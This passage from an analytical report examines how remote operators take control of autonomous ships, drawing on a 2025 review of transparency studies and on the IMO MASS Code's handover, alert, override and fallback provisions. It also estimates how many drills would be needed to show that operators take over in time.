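Automation is transparent if operators can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) covers 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. It places most unsafe actions by operators in deciding whether to take control and in controlling the ship afterwards. One hazard analysis found about 51% more scenarios in which an operator's decision could go wrong during remote control than during supervision. These scenarios are possibilities listed by analysts and do not show how often operators err, but they do suggest that a display designed only for the moment of transfer would stop helping too soon.

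The studies found that explanations improve operators' understanding more reliably than their trust. An operator who understands a poor plan ought to trust it less, so explanations can be useful without increasing trust. A more serious finding is that most guidelines for making automation transparent rest on experience and opinion. The review quotes another author's description of them as "unvalidated guidance".

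One simulator test in the review shows how a display can change a decision. An operator handled the same encounter first with radar alone and then with an added camera with a narrow field of view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was more cautious and safer. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The improvement may have come partly from having seen the encounter before.

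Researchers have tested some parts of the seven-step handover with people, including the Trondheim on-screen request to take control, the layered displays of Madsen and colleagues, and the joystick override of Christensen and colleagues. Porathe presents the summary screen and the copy ashore as design sketches, without results from operators. None of these studies tested the full sequence, from early warning to follow-up, on a ship in regular service.

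### How much an operator has time to read

An operator who reads 200 words a minute would need three seconds to read a ten-word reason, 15 seconds for a 50-word explanation and a full minute for a 200-word one. In the Trondheim trials with 20 seconds until the collision, a 50-word explanation would have left five seconds to act. On the open sea, with 12 minutes available, even a 200-word explanation would leave 11 minutes.

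The number of alerts also matters. Suppose one operator supervises six ships that each send five alerts an hour. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each alert, they take 15 minutes of every hour. If fuller explanations raise this to 90 seconds, the alerts take 45 minutes and leave only 15 for watching the ships. Crews already find alarms of limited help. Only about half of the captains who rated the bridge alarms in their most stressful call considered them effective.

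The 2025 review proposes a system that adapts its explanations to the operator's workload, which it would estimate from signs such as slow responses and recent interventions. It would show an overview, the reasons for a plan, the alternatives or instructions for an emergency takeover. This addresses the right problem, but it adds another piece of automation that can misjudge the situation. For example, it could misinterpret slow responses, because an operator confused by the traffic may need more explanation but one facing too many alarms needs less. The display would also keep changing, so the operator could not learn where to look.

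A fixed layout seems the better starting point. The first screen could always show the reason for the handover, the time left and the planned manoeuvre in the same places, with other information available on request. Designers could then test whether an adaptive version helps operators respond sooner or make better decisions.

### What the MASS Code requires

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 and invited governments to put it into effect on 1 July 2026 (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report* gives the same date. The Code is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" throughout.

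IMO's code for autonomous ships applies to cargo ships covered by the main safety treaty, and IMO invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. The code does not cover passenger ferries, although several of the best-known autonomous projects are ferries.

**Control modes.** The owner must describe which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or program performs each one, and who supervises it and from where. The description must also give the criteria and procedure for changing modes. Each ship's standard record has a table for this, with separate entries for each phase of the voyage.

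Under the Code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to gain situation awareness and assume responsibility. Another provision requires software to let them take over in a time frame that minimises risk and disruption, but neither provision specifies a length of time. The responsible crew and remote operators should also always be "able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions. Read strictly, this would prohibit leaving the bridge empty while the officers sleep. It makes more sense when read with the provision on ample time, as a requirement that operators can always be ready by the time they must take over.

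When control moves between remote control stations, centres and the ship, the necessary information must move with it. Two locations must not be able to control the ship at the same time, and control must not be lost during the transfer. It must be clear both ashore and on board which location has control. These rules address the confusion between consoles on the *John S. McCain*.

The Code's requirements address the failure on *Manawanui* less clearly. Control never left the bridge, so a sign naming the bridge as the control location would have been correct but would not have helped. The crew needed to know that the autopilot was on. The Code requires remote operators to know which systems they can control, and software to give "feedback and confirmation where necessary". An inspector could reasonably treat a prominent mode display as part of that feedback, but the Code does not mention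 one.

The override for an autonomous navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. Independence matters most when the automation has failed, because an override that runs through the same computer could fail with it.

Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert. The alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do, and its sound should lead the operator to the right screen. One trigger is a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" the conditions it was designed for, which allows early warning. A screen that shows alerts from several ships must sort them by ship and let the operator pass a ship's alerts to another workstation. The chapter on alerts does not require a display of the time remaining, which is central to Porathe's proposal.

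Designers should plan each fallback state in advance, assess its risk and make it testable. Depending on the risk, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time, and the ship should be able to notify the crew and the remote operators when it enters one. The anchor should also work automatically or remotely in a fallback state. The exercise on the *MF Estelle* showed that this is important. If a ship goes beyond its fallback states, a contingency plan applies.

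The ship's systems should log enough data to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions, and the owner should keep the data for at least 30 days. The investigators of the *Big Orange XVIII* collision had no such record of the captain's orders.

### The master and the operators ashore

Every ship under the Code has a human master who is responsible for it in all control modes and has the means to intervene. The master should receive the ship's alerts at all times. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time.

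The master may work ashore only if nobody is on board, and should otherwise be on the ship. If an uncrewed ship picked up two technicians for the last part of a voyage, a master would have to board with them, even if an operator ashore continued to steer. The person steering and the person responsible would then be in different places, and each would have to know what the other was doing. According to IMO, the committee saw no need at this stage for separate rules on how masters may delegate their tasks.

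When command passes to a remote operations centre, or from one centre to another, the new master needs enough time to gain situation awareness and must be fully familiar with the ship before assuming responsibility. Krogness described an arrangement in which a second crew ashore takes responsibility when several ships have problems at once. If command also passes to that crew, the new master would have to know the ship beforehand, since nobody can become familiar with a ship during an emergency.

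Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those the international convention on training requires of seafarers. They also need training in remote operation, must show that they can do the work, and should take part in drills. These are sensible precautions for cargo ships, even though gamers did as well as navigators with the small ferry in the Trondheim experiment.

The wording leaves some doubt about how firm this rule is. Elsewhere in the Code, national authorities "may" consider the convention's standards for jobs ashore, and may treat a remote operations centre as if it were directly connected to the bridge. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of such centres to decide this, but the committee's working group kept the text.

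The Code sets no limit on how many ships one operator may supervise. According to the Code, however, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reassessing the assumptions behind the approval.

### The timetable for a mandatory code

Before making the voluntary Code binding, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" in which governments and companies will report how the Code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to design this phase, and the committee planned to take it up at its session in December 2026. According to IMO, work on the mandatory code will start in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

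Several delegations considered the target dates of 2030 for adoption and 2032 for entry into force unrealistic, and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit.

The committee also postponed a proposal by Saudi Arabia to include human-automation interaction in the Code, and will consider it during the experience-building phase. The published Code already covers oversight, alerts and override, but the harder questions about how people and automation work together remain for the mandatory version.

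### Whether "ample time" is enough

A goal-based rule sets the result a ship must achieve and leaves the method to its designers. Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, argues in *MASS Momentum* that regulators have a responsibility to provide strong oversight as autonomous ships spread, and describes the whole Code as goal-based. IMO describes only the third part as goal-based and the first two as prescriptive. The words "ample time" are in the second part but work like a goal, because somebody still has to decide what they mean for each ship.

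That decision falls to the ship's flag state or to an organisation it has authorised to issue certificates, usually a classification society. IMO's three-second limit for changing to manual steering is much easier to apply, because a surveyor can check it with a stopwatch.

A single minimum warning time for every handover would work badly, however, because the right limit depends on the ship, the waters and what the operator is doing. If the rule required five minutes' warning, a canal ferry could not comply, even if its operator sat at the controls and needed only ten seconds, because another boat can become a danger within a minute. An ocean-going ship could comply and still be unsafe if its officers were asleep and needed 20 minutes.

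Leaving out a number lets different authorities interpret "ample" differently. One might accept an emergency warning of three minutes, because that is roughly the average response time the captains reported to Wróbel and colleagues. Another might require at least ten, because that was the longest they reported. Shipowners would then have a reason to register with the more lenient authority.

Proving that a handover is fast enough is also harder than it sounds. Suppose an owner runs unannounced drills and the operator is ready before the deadline every time. To show with 95% confidence that operators are late in less than a share *p* of handovers, the number of successful drills has to be at least

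*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of late responses to rule out | Drills needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At one drill a week, 299 drills would take almost six years. The calculation is also valid only if the drills are independent and as difficult as real emergencies, which they rarely are.

A reliable fallback state makes the task easier. If operators are late in 1% of handovers and the fallback fails in 1% of those cases, the ship is left without protection once in 10,000 handovers. The owner could then test each part to the 1% level, but this works only if the two failures have separate causes. A storm that overloads the operator may also be too strong for the thrusters that hold the ship in place.

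Regulators could require owners to declare handover times without setting the same times for every ship. For each control mode, the owner would state how long the automation can keep the ship safe, how long the slowest operator needs to take over, and how long the automation waits before it starts a fallback. The owner would also have to explain how it arrived at these times, and a surveyor could check them in drills. A flag state could ask for these declarations now, because the Code's standard forms already have space for the conditions that trigger each fallback state and the conditions on transferring control to each centre.

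The experience-building phase could supply the missing data. IMO lists proposals from Japan and the industry group One Sea for standard reporting, while some delegations warned against making it too burdensome. Recording three things for each handover would add little work: when the alert sounded, when the operator had confirmed control, and how much longer the automation could have kept the ship safe. The first two can come from the ship's log. The third is an estimate that would be wrong when the automation misread the situation, so investigators would need to check it after every near miss.
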